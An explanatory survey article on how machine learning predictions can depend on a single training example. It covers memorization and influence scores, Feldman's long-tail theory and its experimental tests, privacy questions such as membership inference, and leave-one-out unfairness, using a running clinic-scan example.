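# Predictions that depend on a single training example: memorization, influence, privacy and trust

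## What it means for a prediction to depend on one training example

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Developers fit a model to a collection of examples, called the training data, and the model then makes predictions for new inputs. Most predictions depend on many examples. If a hospital deletes one of ten thousand scans of healthy lungs and retrains its model, the new model will almost certainly return the same result for the next healthy patient. But a few predictions depend on one particular example, and the model would give a different answer if it were retrained without that example and nothing else changed.

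Predictions that depend on a single training example cluster where examples are scarce, because no other example can supply the same answer. They are therefore easy to overlook in a model's average accuracy, even though they matter when the stakes are high. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) name healthcare, finance and security as high-stakes uses of machine learning. In all three, a wrong prediction can do one person harm that is difficult to undo. A missed diagnosis can give a treatable disease time to become untreatable. If a lender's model underrates an applicant, that person may lose a house or a business. A false face match can lead police to arrest somebody who was never at the scene.

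### How training works

A training example, or record, usually consists of an input, such as the pixels of a scan, and a label, the answer the developers want for that input, such as "pneumonia". A neural network, the kind of model behind most current image and language systems, computes its output from the input using a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as the difference between the model's prediction and the label.

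The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. The training procedure computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch, often for many thousands of steps. A single example affects the model through the few steps whose batches include it, and those steps change the same weights as the steps for all the other examples.

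Two training runs on identical data rarely end with identical weights. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) lists the usual sources of this training randomness: random starting weights, the shuffled order of the batches, random alterations to the training inputs, layers that randomly switch off parts of the network, and differences in hardware and software. A model trained with an example and one trained without it may therefore disagree for reasons unrelated to the example, so the definitions below use probabilities over many runs.

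### One rare scan among a thousand

The dependence is easiest to see in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no weights. It stores its training examples and gives each new input the label of the most similar stored one. Suppose a clinic has stored 1,000 scans, 999 labelled "healthy" and one, scan 417, labelled with a rare disease. A new patient has the same disease, and their scan resembles scan 417 more than any other stored scan. The classifier correctly returns the rare disease.

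If we delete scan 417 and classify the same patient again, the most similar of the remaining 999 scans is a healthy one, so the classifier returns "healthy". This is a leave-one-out comparison, which keeps the input and the method the same but removes one training example. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace it to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who called it case deletion diagnostics in 1982. The comparison takes almost no computation for a nearest-neighbour classifier, but a neural network has to be retrained from the start on the 999 scans.

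An obvious precaution is to let three neighbours vote. The new patient's three nearest scans are scan 417 and two healthy ones, and "healthy" wins by two to one. Without scan 417 a third healthy scan takes its place and the vote is unanimous. The diagnosis no longer depends on any single scan, but it is now wrong either way, and it will stay wrong until the clinic has stored a second scan of the disease. (Whether accurate models in general have to memorize rare examples is a larger argument, and it starts from this difficulty.)

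One scan can also affect the diagnoses of many patients. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) considers data made up of many distinct kinds of case, where cases of the same kind are closer to one another than to any other case. If only one example of a kind is stored, a nearest-neighbour classifier gives that example's label to every new case of that kind. Scan 417 would therefore determine the diagnosis of every later patient with the disease, and if a clerk had entered the wrong disease for it, all of those patients would get the same wrong diagnosis.

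Clinical geneticists already use software whose predictions can depend on a single reference image, which is close to depending on a single training example. GestaltMatcher compares a photograph of a patient's face with a gallery of photographs of diagnosed patients, and it can match the patient to a disorder once the gallery holds one image of someone with that disorder. *GestaltMatcher Database* (Lesmann, Hustinx and colleagues, 2024) describes a gallery of 10,980 images of 8,346 patients with 581 rare disorders. That is an average of about 14 patients per disorder, and the rarest disorders will have fewer.

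### Influence and the memorization score

Write $S$ for the training data, $S^{\setminus i}$ for the same data without example $i$, $A$ for the training procedure and $h$ for the model it produces. The influence of example $i$ on the prediction of output $y$ for input $x$ is

$$\mathrm{infl}(i; x, y) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x)=y] \;-\; \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x)=y].$$

The first term is the share of training runs on the full data that produce a model that outputs $y$ for $x$. The second is the same share when example $i$ is left out of the training data. The output $y$ can be any answer of interest, and we don't need to know whether it is correct.

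The memorization score is the case where $x$ and $y$ are the input and label of example $i$ itself:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \mathrm{infl}(i; x_i, y_i).$$

Feldman introduced the memorization score, and *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) used one formula to define both memorization and influence. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) restates these definitions as self-influence, a training example's effect on the model's prediction on that same example, and cross-influence, its effect on the prediction on another example.

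Training a nearest-neighbour classifier involves no randomness, so every probability in the clinic example is 0 or 1. While scan 417 is in the data, it is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero.

| Classifier | Example removed | Input and output | With | Without | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neighbour | Scan 417 | New patient, "rare disease" | 1 | 0 | Influence 1 |
| One neighbour | Scan 417 | Scan 417, "rare disease" | 1 | 0 | Memorization score 1 |
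| Three neighbours | Scan 417 | New patient, "rare disease" | 0 | 0 | Influence 0 |
| Three neighbours | Scan 417 | Scan 417, "rare disease" | 0 | 0 | Memorization score 0 |
| One neighbour | An ordinary healthy scan | That same scan, "healthy" | 1 | 1 | Memorization score 0 |

With a neural network, influence would be a fraction. If 80 of 100 training runs with scan 417 produced a model that predicted the rare disease for the new patient, and 5 of 100 runs without it did, the influence would be 0.75. Influence can also be negative. For example, a diseased scan labeled "healthy" lowers the chance of a correct diagnosis for patients with similar scans. There is no natural cut-off between memorized labels and the rest. Feldman suggests a fixed constant such as 0.5, while Feldman and Zhang used 0.25 for memorization and 0.15 for influence on another example.

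A training example can contribute to a prediction even if its influence score is 0. Suppose the clinic's training data includes two scans of the rare disease, both close to the new patient's. Deleting either scan doesn't change the diagnosis, because the other is still there to support it. Each scan therefore has an influence of 0, even though deleting both would lose the diagnosis.

Leave-one-out comparisons take a lot of computation for neural networks. Feldman and Zhang estimate that scoring every example in a data set of 50,000 to within a standard deviation of 0.1 would take millions of training runs. They instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70 percent of the data, and for each example compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. This lets them use every model to estimate the influence of every example, but it measures a slightly different quantity.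 In the case of the clinic with two rare scans, about 30 percent of the portions that lack one scan also lack the other, so each scan gets an influence of roughly 0.3, whereas a strict leave-one-out comparison gives 0.

Even so, the method found real cases like scan 417. In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Feldman and Zhang identified 1,462 test images, 2.92 percent of the test set, for which some memorized training image had an estimated influence of at least 0.15. For 1,298 of them, only one training image met these criteria. This threshold is low. An influence of 0.15 makes the correct answer noticeably more likely, but in many of these cases the model would often have been right, or often wrong, whether or not it had trained on that image.

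### Four separate questions

People who worry that a model depends on scan 417 may mean any of four things, and showing that one is true does not show whether the others are.

They may be asking whether the model fits the scan, meaning that it returns the correct label for scan 417. Fitting is weaker than memorizing. The one-neighbour classifier fits all 1,000 scans but memorizes only one label, since removing an ordinary healthy scan from the training data would not change the label it receives. Feldman shows that the probability of error on a training example equals the probability of error when that example is left out of the training data, minus its memorization score. So if a model fits an example whose label could not be predicted from the remaining data, it must have memorized that label.

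A model can memorize scan 417 without the scan changing anyone else's diagnosis. Imagine a classifier that first checks whether a new scan is identical, pixel for pixel, to a stored one. If so, it returns the stored label, and otherwise it uses the majority label of three neighbours. Scan 417 has a memorization score of 1 here and no influence on the new patient's diagnosis. In practice, most memorized examples also seem to have little influence on other predictions. In Feldman and Zhang's experiments, about 32 percent of ImageNet's training images had memorization estimates of 0.3 or more, but the search found only 1,641 pairs in which a memorized training image noticeably influenced the prediction for a test image. Part of the gap arises because the test set is much smaller than the training set and cannot contain a close match for every unusual training image.

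The remaining two questions, both about privacy, are whether an outsider can tell that scan 417 was in the training data (membership inference) and whether the model will repeat what the scan contains. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example to show that the answers can differ. Each record is a long string of random bits, and a program publishes only whether the two bits in each successive pair are equal. Anyone who has a record can check it against the published pattern and will almost never mistake an outside record for one in the data, but someone without the record cannot guess any single bit better than by tossing a coin.

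Trained language models can show the same gap. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) took the 1,000 text samples that their test marked most strongly as training data for a model with 140 million weights. Of these, 713 really were training data, but the model had no meaningful probability of reproducing any of them. The model was small and had trained on each text once, so the finding does not show that larger models would also fail to reproduce their training texts. It does show that detecting a record in the training data is poor evidence that the model will reproduce it. Extracting a memorized text, however, demonstrates that the text was in the training data, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes.

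### Memorizing a label and reproducing a text

The word "memorization" has two uses in this literature. In the clinic, it means memorizing a label, the few words that the model attaches to one input. The classifier can memorize the label of scan 417 without ever outputting any of the scan's pixels. For language models, the word usually refers to memorizing the text itself. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe this as the model assigning unusually high probability to specific sequences from its training data, and compare it to a weighted die with a 95 percent chance of landing on three.

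Researchers have several terms for degrees of this dependence. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) uses "verbatim memorization" for exact reproduction and "k-eidetic memorization" for a string that appears in at most k training examples and that some prompt can make the model produce. *FictionalQA* (2025) adds "factual memorization", where the model's output conveys the content of a training text in entirely different words. It also reports that models very often learn a fact without reproducing any document that states it.

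None of these definitions involves leaving an example out, so a text can count as memorized even if its reproduction doesn't depend on any single copy. A language model may reproduce word for word a poem that appears on a thousand web pages, but removing one of those pages would change almost nothing, so each copy has an influence near zero. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* gives heavy duplication as a common cause of verbatim memorization. When a text occurs only once, as a patient's discharge letter might, reproducing it does depend on one example. The leave-one-out comparison then works for the letter as it did for the scan, with the opening words as $x$ and the rest of the letter as $y$.

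## Why accurate models memorize rare examples

Suppose a clinic has only one scan of a rare disease to train a classifier on. The classifier will miss the disease unless it memorizes the scan's label, but if it does, it will memorize the label even if a clerk entered it wrongly. Feldman proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, any algorithm whose average error is close to the lowest achievable has to memorize the labels of rare examples like this one, including many labels that turn out to be useless.

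The proof addressed the puzzle of why deep networks memorize their training labels. They typically fit 95 to 100 percent of these labels, even on tasks where they get only 50 to 80 percent of new cases right. On ImageNet, their training accuracy can exceed 90 percent even after researchers replace the labels with random ones, which can only be learned individually. Textbook theory treats memorization as overfitting because fitting one odd example makes a model more complex without improving its predictions on new cases. By that theory, a well-tuned training procedure should leave the odd example misclassified. Earlier theorists had shown that fitting nearly all the training labels can be harmless, but not why it would help.

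### From a long tail to memorization

Feldman starts by treating each class as a mixture of subpopulations, which are groups of similar cases that share a label. Pictures of birds, for instance, can be grouped by species, and then by whether the bird appears in close-up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a sizeable share of all cases. Detailed annotations of SUN, a collection of photographs for object detection, show this pattern both across classes and within single classes such as "bus".

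The argument also assumes that, for some subpopulations, a model can't infer the label from the rest of the data, either because no pattern connects them to the other examples or because no practical algorithm can find it. The model can do little better than guess on such a subpopulation until the training data includes an example from it.

The remaining premise is that a single example looks the same whether it comes from a subpopulation worth learning or from one too rare to matter. With $n$ training examples, a subpopulation that makes up about $1/n$ of all cases will often supply exactly one of them, and a model that learns its label gets an extra $1/n$ of future cases right. A far rarer subpopulation can also supply one example by luck, but learning its label is nearly useless because another such case will hardly ever arrive. Feldman calls the first kind of subpopulation "atypical"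 and the second kind "outliers".

In one of Feldman's illustrations, a model is trained on 10,000 examples. Half of all cases come from 5,000 subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and the other half come from 50 million subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 100 million. About 1,840 of the more common subpopulations will supply exactly one training example (a singleton), and so will about 5,000 of the extremely rare ones. Only the first group, 27 percent of the singletons, is worth memorizing. An algorithm given the true frequencies could skip the rest and lose almost no accuracy. Without the frequencies, it must either memorize the useless singletons too or give up some of the useful ones. Memorizing them all is better here, because a correct label does no harm even if it is never needed again.

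### What an unlearned singleton costs

Feldman's theorem puts a price on each singleton that a model fails to fit. Write $\mathrm{err}(A)$ for the expected error rate of algorithm $A$ on new cases, $\mathrm{opt}$ for the lowest error rate that any algorithm could achieve from the same amount of data, and $U$ for the number of singletons that the trained model mislabels. Then

$$\mathrm{err}(A) \;\ge\; \mathrm{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[U], \qquad \tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]},$$

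where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation picked at random and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average.

A subpopulation with frequency $\alpha$ supplies exactly one of the $n$ examples with probability $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$. The denominator of $\tau_1$ averages this probability over subpopulations, the numerator does the same after multiplying by $\alpha$, and the factor $n$ cancels. So $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that supplied exactly one example. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) describes the same quantity as the probability that a test case comes from the subpopulation of a given singleton. A model that mislabels the singleton will also mislabel that test case, so each mislabelled singleton adds $\tau_1$ to the error rate. In the example with two frequencies, $\tau_1$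 is about $0.27/n$, and Feldman calculates that an algorithm that fits only half of the training data has an error rate more than 13 percentage points above the optimum.

The main numerical illustration uses the Zipf distribution, a standard model of long tails in which the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$ and about 17 percent of the examples are singletons. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and the algorithm can only guess the label of a singleton it has not memorized. It gets nine in ten of them wrong, and the excess error is at least

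$$\underbrace{0.17\,n \times 0.9}_{\text{mislabelled singletons}} \times \underbrace{0.47/n}_{\tau_1} \approx 0.07.$$

The best algorithm has an error rate of about 15 percent in this setting, with all errors on subpopulations missing from the training data. Failing to memorize the singletons therefore raises the error rate from about 15 to about 22 percent. With two classes, a guess is right half the time, and the same multiplication gives an increase of 4 percentage points, which matches the figure Feldman reports.

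How much accuracy a model loses by not memorizing depends on the shape of the tail. If no subpopulations have frequencies near $1/n$, the data may still contain many singletons, but nearly all of them come from outliers, and Feldman shows that ignoring them barely reduces accuracy. More data reduces the loss, but slowly. For a Zipf distribution over 5,000 subpopulations with ten classes, Feldman calculates that capping every memorization score at 0.5 lowers accuracy by 3.5 percentage points with 10,000 training examples and by 1.5 points with 50,000.

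Even when some labels are wrong, fitting a singleton's label remains the best policy if that label is more likely to be right than any other. Not fitting it increases the expected error by $\tau_1$ multiplied by the margin of confidence in that label. An algorithm with near-optimal accuracy will therefore memorize a clerk's wrong label on scan 417, because it has no way to detect the mistake and most such labels are correct. But when a healthy scan has a wrong label, hundreds of similar scans supply the right one, so memorizing the wrong label is unnecessary and can do harm.

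This version of the theorem applies to cases that recur exactly, which photographs and scans almost never do. To extend it, Feldman assumes that a model's prediction for a training example tends to carry over to the rest of its subpopulation. The extra error from not fitting the example is then proportional to the strength of this link. The link is strong for nearest-neighbour classifiers when subpopulations are well separated, and Feldman proves that it also holds for some linear classifiers in high dimensions. For deep networks, the assumption rests on an analogy with these two kinds of classifier. Without the link, memorizing a label doesn't improve predictions for new patients, as in the earlier example of a classifier that checks for pixel-for-pixel copies.

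### Why irrelevant details may have to stay

Brown and colleagues show that a model cannot always memorize the label of an example like scan 417 and discard almost everything else about the patient, even though the label is only a few bits of information. In one of their tasks, each example is a string of $d$ bits. Within each subpopulation, the bits at a small set of positions are fixed and the rest are uniformly random. The algorithm has to identify which subpopulation a new string belongs to.

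With many examples of a subpopulation, an algorithm could compare them and keep only the positions where they all agree. With only one, it has no way to identify the fixed positions. A new string from the same subpopulation will match the stored example at every fixed position and, by chance, at about half of the others. The algorithm can recognize the new string by this unusually high agreement, but only if it keeps much of the stored string, including the coin tosses. Similarly, scan 417 might show a shadow on the lung, an old rib fracture and a pacemaker. A radiologist knows which of these belongs to the disease, but an algorithm with one example and no medical knowledge has no way to identify it, so discarding any of them risks losing the sign that matters.

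Brown and colleagues prove that every algorithm with near-optimal accuracy on this task must produce a model that holds an amount of irrelevant information proportional to $nd$, the size of the whole data set. They prove a stronger result for a task modelled on text prediction. Each subpopulation has its own reference string, each training example is a prefix of that string, and the model must predict the bit that follows a new prefix. The new prefix can end anywhere, so any stored bit may be the answer. As accuracy on this second task approaches the optimum, the model must contain nearly all the information in a large subset of the training examples.

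These results concern how much information the model contains and do not by themselves show that anyone could extract it. However, Brown and colleagues trained simple classifiers on artificial data for the first task and, using only the classifiers' outputs, recovered on average more than 97 percent of the bits of the singletons.

The proofs also assume that subpopulations are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language or images. They expect weaker versions of the results to hold without this assumption, provided that examples mix useful and irrelevant information and the algorithm cannot tell which is which. Models need to memorize less as the amount of data grows. If $N$ subpopulations are equally common, about 37 percent of the examples in a data set of size $N$ are singletons, but a data set several times larger than $N \log N$ will probably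 contain none. On some of the tasks, a model trained on enough data can be exponentially smaller for the same accuracy.

### Testing the theory on photographs

There is no direct way to check the theorem on real data, because a collection of photographs doesn't show how frequent each subpopulation is. Feldman and Zhang instead tested a consequence of the theorem. If memorizing singletons helps, a model should classify many test images correctly mainly because it memorized one particular training image for each. Their 2020 results were the first direct evidence for the theory.

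They used the datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet.

1. Draw a random 70 percent of the training images, train a network on them from scratch, and repeat until there are 2,000 networks. (For MNIST and CIFAR-100 there were 4,000.)
2. For each training image, separate the networks that trained on it, about 1,400, from the roughly 600 that did not.
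3. Subtract the share of the second group that labels the image correctly from the share of the first group that does. The difference estimates the image's memorization score.
4. Make the same subtraction for each test image. The difference estimates the influence of the training image on the prediction for that test image.
5. Keep the pairs of the same class in which the training image has a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence on the test image of at least 0.15.

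In symbols, if $I_k$ is the set of training images that network $h_k$ saw, the estimated influence of training image $i$ on test image $j$, with input $x'_j$ and label $y'_j$, is

$$\Pr_k[h_k(x'_j)=y'_j \mid i \in I_k] - \Pr_k[h_k(x'_j)=y'_j \mid i \notin I_k].$$

| Data set | High-influence pairs | Test images in them | Share of test set | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
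| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

MNIST has few pairs because handwritten digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples, so few of them are rare. In the two harder collections, most of the affected test images have a single influential training image, as the theory requires.

Feldman and Zhang then deleted the influential training images from CIFAR-100, at most 2 percent of the training set, and retrained. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 percent. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.14 to 45.38 percent. That drop accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, so most of the benefit of these training images went to a small set of similar test images. This is strong evidence for the mechanism Feldman described.

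The evidence that memorized images as a whole are especially valuable is weaker. Deleting the roughly 32 percent of ImageNet's training images with memorization estimates of at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while deleting an equal number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. Deleting an image also removes whatever it teaches about common features, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure the value of memorization alone. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) reports a similarly modest effect in a comparison between a network with 66 million weights and a linear model too simple to memorize rare examples. The network's advantage narrowed slightly as the researchers removed more of the most memorized training examples, which they identified using approximate scores.

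#### Thresholds, subsets and old networks

The influence threshold of 0.15 serves only to exclude noise. Each estimate compares 1,400 networks with 600 others, so chance gives it a standard deviation of up to about 0.024. ImageNet has tens of millions of same-class pairs, so a threshold of 0.1 could let in hundreds of false ones, while at 0.15 chance should contribute almost none. Feldman and Zhang chose 0.15 by running the CIFAR-100 search twice. The runs found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, with about 82 percent of each run's pairs appearing in the other. Weaker dependences certainly exist, but the method cannot distinguish them from chance.

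Influences above 0.4 almost always involve near-duplicates or photographs from one series. These pairs result partly from how people assembled the collections, and they provide little evidence about rare subpopulations. But more than 80 percent of the pairs have influences below 0.4, and most of those show similar objects in separate photographs.

Training on 70 percent of the data makes rare images look rarer than they are. If two training images are equivalent, each receives an influence of roughly 0.3, as with the clinic's two rare scans, although deleting either one alone would change nothing. This inflates the number of pairs, but it should not inflate the number of test images with a single influential training image, because both equivalent images exceed the threshold. If three images are equivalent, the influence of each falls to about 0.09, and the search misses all three.

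Feldman and Zhang also used old networks, mainly ResNet50, a standard image classifier from 2016, and trained them only on the collection under test. On CIFAR-100, three other designs from that period memorized similar sets of images, but the sets differed more when the designs differed more in accuracy. The counts may therefore not apply to much more accurate models, or to models first trained on broader data.

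### When other data could supply the label

The theory assumes that some labels cannot be inferred from the rest of the data. That assumption fails when all examples carry the same signal, and accuracy may then even require a poor fit to the training data. Ranade and Sahai (2026) construct such a case in *The Fourth Quadrant*. Each input has one large coordinate that carries the signal and many coordinates of noise, and the task is to predict a number that depends only on the signal.

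Suppose we train a linear predictor on a single example with the answer 1. The signal coordinate has an average squared size of 100, and there are 1,000 noise coordinates, each with an average squared size of 1. One gradient step from zero makes the predictor proportional to the training example, so we can only choose its scale. If we scale it to fit the training answer exactly, its squared error on new cases is about 0.83, hardly better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. Scaling it up tenfold reduces the error to about 0.09 but raises the prediction for the training example from 1 to 10. This happens because the example's own noise inflates its prediction, while the independent noise in a new case mostly cancels out.

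This setting has no rare subpopulations, so the result does not contradict Feldman's theorem. It does rule out the broader claim people sometimes draw from the theorem, that accurate models must always fit their training data. The result is also specific to linear predictors, and Ranade and Sahai show that combining the examples nonlinearly avoids the conflict.

Real data lies between these extremes, because rare cases share features with common ones. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, model each example as a combination of a few features with long-tailed frequencies, rather than as a member of a separate subpopulation. Suppose a training example contains two common features and one that appears nowhere else. The other examples determine what the common features contribute to the answer, so the remainder must come from the rare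 one. Zhou and colleagues prove that a linear model can learn many such rare features from one appearance each, and can then predict correctly for a new case that combines several of them, even if no training example did.

They found the same effect in small neural networks trained to add up three images. Most images were digits, but some were handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection, and each kind of character appeared exactly once in the training data. Networks that processed each image separately before adding could handle test cases with two of these characters if they had memorized the training data. Results were much worse for networks that took in the three images as one picture, and when the researchers applied strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages memorization.

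Shared features therefore change what a model memorizes more than they remove the need to memorize. They also let one example affect more predictions. In Zhou and colleagues' setting, a correct answer can depend on two singletons at once, so deleting either would make the answer wrong.

#### Larger and pretrained models

Developers now often start with a pretrained model, which has already been trained on a large general dataset, and adapt it to a specific task. The pretrained model may have learned patterns that make a rare label predictable, and the clinic's single scan would then matter less than Feldman's premise implies.

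Tests that retrain only a network's last layer can miss memorization in its earlier layers. Feldman and Zhang trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer on thousands of random subsets. Only 38 training images had memorization estimates above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The frozen layers had already been trained on every image, including those that each subset left out, and Feldman and Zhang concluded that most memorization takes place in these earlier layers. If a clinic adapts a pretrained model by retraining its last layer, leaving out one of the clinic's own scans might not change a diagnosis, even if that diagnosis depends on a similar image in the pretraining data.

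Pretrained models also memorize. *Captured by Captions* (2025) examines CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, using a score that compares models trained with and without particular image–caption pairs. The larger of two versions had a slightly higher average score (0.457 against 0.438), so greater size did not reduce memorization. This average doesn't measure how many test predictions depend on a single pair. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) replaced individual layers in image models that learn without labels. Accuracy on later tasks fell most when the replaced layers were the ones that memorized most. This fits the view that memorization helps, although those layers may also matter for other reasons.

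Rare inputs can lead to a different failure in language models. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) compares ordinary reasoning problems with versions built from less frequent items. Memorization scores were higher on the rare versions in three of four tasks. The paper attributes this to models falling back on common patterns from pretraining that did not fit the problem, which led to more errors. Memorization here means relying on phrases seen many times, so the finding does not affect Feldman's theorem. But it shows that a pretrained model's answer to a rare case need not come from a rare example, even when it looks memorized.

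None of these studies repeats the search for predictions that depend on a single training image using a large pretrained model. There is good evidence that such models memorize, but the counts of these predictions still come from networks trained from scratch on a single dataset.

### Memorization that does not help

A model can also memorize far more than accuracy requires. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) suppressed memorization without deleting any examples. In one respect, this makes their test closer to Feldman's claim than the removal experiments are. They gave every training image a second, random label and added a small extra layer trained to predict it from the network's final features. A random label is unrelated to what the image shows, so the extra layer can succeed only if the features identify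 the individual image. By the end of training on ImageNet, it predicted about 70 percent of the random labels. To suppress memorization, they then penalized the main network whenever the extra layer succeeded.

On the full ImageNet collection, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5 percent. On CIFAR-100 it lowered test accuracy for two different network designs, even at small strengths. When Becker and colleagues trained on only part of ImageNet, the benefit disappeared, even though the networks memorized more. They suggest that suppressing memorization makes a network rely on features that the images of a class share. These features reflect the class when there are many images, but may be accidents of the sample when there are few. Consistent with this, on a version of ImageNet with a long tail of small classes, networks trained with the penalty could no longer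 predict the small classes correctly.

The gain on full ImageNet is also only limited evidence that memorization isn't useful. The penalty acted only on the last layer's features, and the earlier layers came to hold more information about individual images. When Becker and colleagues applied the penalty to every layer, memorization fell throughout the network, but test accuracy did not improve. Some memorization in the earlier layers may therefore still have been useful.

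Theoretical work is similarly divided. According to *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025), earlier analyses of small networks assumed that all examples carry the same kind of noise and concluded that memorizing details specific to one example is harmful. The paper's analysis allows for differences between examples and offers a justification for memorizing the atypical ones.

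Wrong labels are the clearest case of memorization without benefit. *Captured by Captions* gave some images the wrong captions, and those pairs had an average memorization score of 0.586, against 0.440 for the correct pairs. The damage may stay small, because the score of the correct pairs hardly changed. *Reason to Rote* (2025) proposes a reason for this in language models trained on data that includes wrong answers. The models it studies store the wrong answers by slightly shifting the activity of existing neurons, and the general method those neurons carry out still works on clean inputs.

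How much a network memorizes also depends on engineering choices unrelated to rare cases. Batch normalization, a common technique, makes training faster and more stable by rescaling the values inside a network according to their mean and spread in the current batch. In *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026) trained image classifiers with and without it on datasets in which they had deliberately corrupted some labels. The networks with batch normalization fitted more of the wrong labels in every dataset and at every corruption rate, and fitted them sooner.

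Doan and colleagues' explanation is that typical and unusual examples produce very different values in the same batch. The scale of the normalization grows to fit the unusual examples, but the spread it divides by comes mostly from the typical ones. The ratio of scale to spread multiplies the effect of each training step on an unusual example. Limiting this ratio reduced memorization of outliers, and they report that the networks kept their accuracy on new cases. This does not refute Feldman's lower bound, because many of the corrupted labels were surrounded by plenty of correct ones, and the theory gives no reason to memorize such labels. But it means a high memorization score is not enough to establish that the memorization was necessary.

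An algorithm would do better still if it memorized only the useful singletons. Feldman's argument rules this out only if the algorithm has no further information about them. Li and colleagues criticize existing theory for failing to separate valid but unusual examples from noise. They suggest possible signals beyond frequency, such as whether separately trained models agree about an example and whether small alterations to the input change the prediction. Such signals could weaken the premise that useful and useless singletons look alike, which also limits how far anyone can trust a prediction based on one of them. For scan 417, the most useful extra information would probably come from outside the training data, such as a second radiologist's reading or a laboratory test that confirms the disease.

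## Dependence on an example and the instability of training

When developers delete one record and retrain a neural network, its prediction about somebody may change because of randomness in training rather than the record's contents. Feldman and Zhang guarded against this by averaging over hundreds of networks trained with and without each image. Comparing a single pair of models takes far less computation, and Black and Fredrikson (2021) used such comparisons in *Leave-one-out Unfairness* to estimate how often one person's record changes a prediction about somebody else.

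### Defining leave-one-out unfairness

A person's leave-one-out unfairness (LUF) is the largest change in the probability of any answer for that person that the removal of one training record can cause. In the notation used for influence,

$$\mathrm{LUF}(x) = \max_{i,\,y}\,\bigl|\mathrm{infl}(i;x,y)\bigr|.$$

A person's LUF is therefore the size of the strongest influence, positive or negative, that any single record has on their prediction. The new patient in the one-neighbour clinic has a LUF of 1, because deleting scan 417 is certain to change the diagnosis. If three neighbours vote, the patient's LUF is 0 even though the diagnosis is wrong, because LUF measures only the prediction's consistency.

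An older measure, leave-one-out stability, averages how much the error on each training example changes when that same example is removed. Black and Fredrikson construct a case with three data points where this average is zero, yet every point's prediction changes when some other point is missing. They take a maximum over removals because an average can hide a few people whose predictions are very unstable. To describe a whole population, they then average LUF over people. (Differential privacy puts an upper limit on LUF.)

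### Removing one record from five datasets

For each of five datasets, Black and Fredrikson trained a baseline network, removed one randomly chosen record, retrained, and noted whose predictions had changed. They repeated this for 100 records per dataset, or 50 for the face photographs, where training took more computation. Within each experiment they fixed the starting weights and the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices, and made the graphics processors work deterministically. Every probability in the definition was therefore 0 or 1. A person counted as affected if at least one of the removals changed their prediction.

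| Dataset | What the network predicts | Accuracy | People or items affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Whether a person is creditworthy | 75% | About 7% |
| Adult | Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 84% | About 10% |
| Seizure | Whether a brain recording shows a seizure | 97% | About 4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | The type of a garment | 91% | 6–8% |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | Whether two photographs show the same person | 87% | About 77% |

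One of the income models predicted, with 0.87 confidence, that a self-employed 51-year-old woman with a bachelor's degree earned more than $50,000. Black and Fredrikson removed the record of a 39-year-old man in the service industry with an 11th-grade education and retrained the model, which then predicted the opposite for her. Black and Fredrikson could see no connection between the two records. The same removal changed 603 predictions, about 2 percent of the dataset.

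In an initial face-matching experiment with 25 removals, about 12 percent of predictions changed between datasets that differed in one image, while accuracy changed by less than 2 percentage points. For one pair of visibly different people, the model's confidence in a match was 0.84 when a third person's image was in the training data and 0.07 when it was not.

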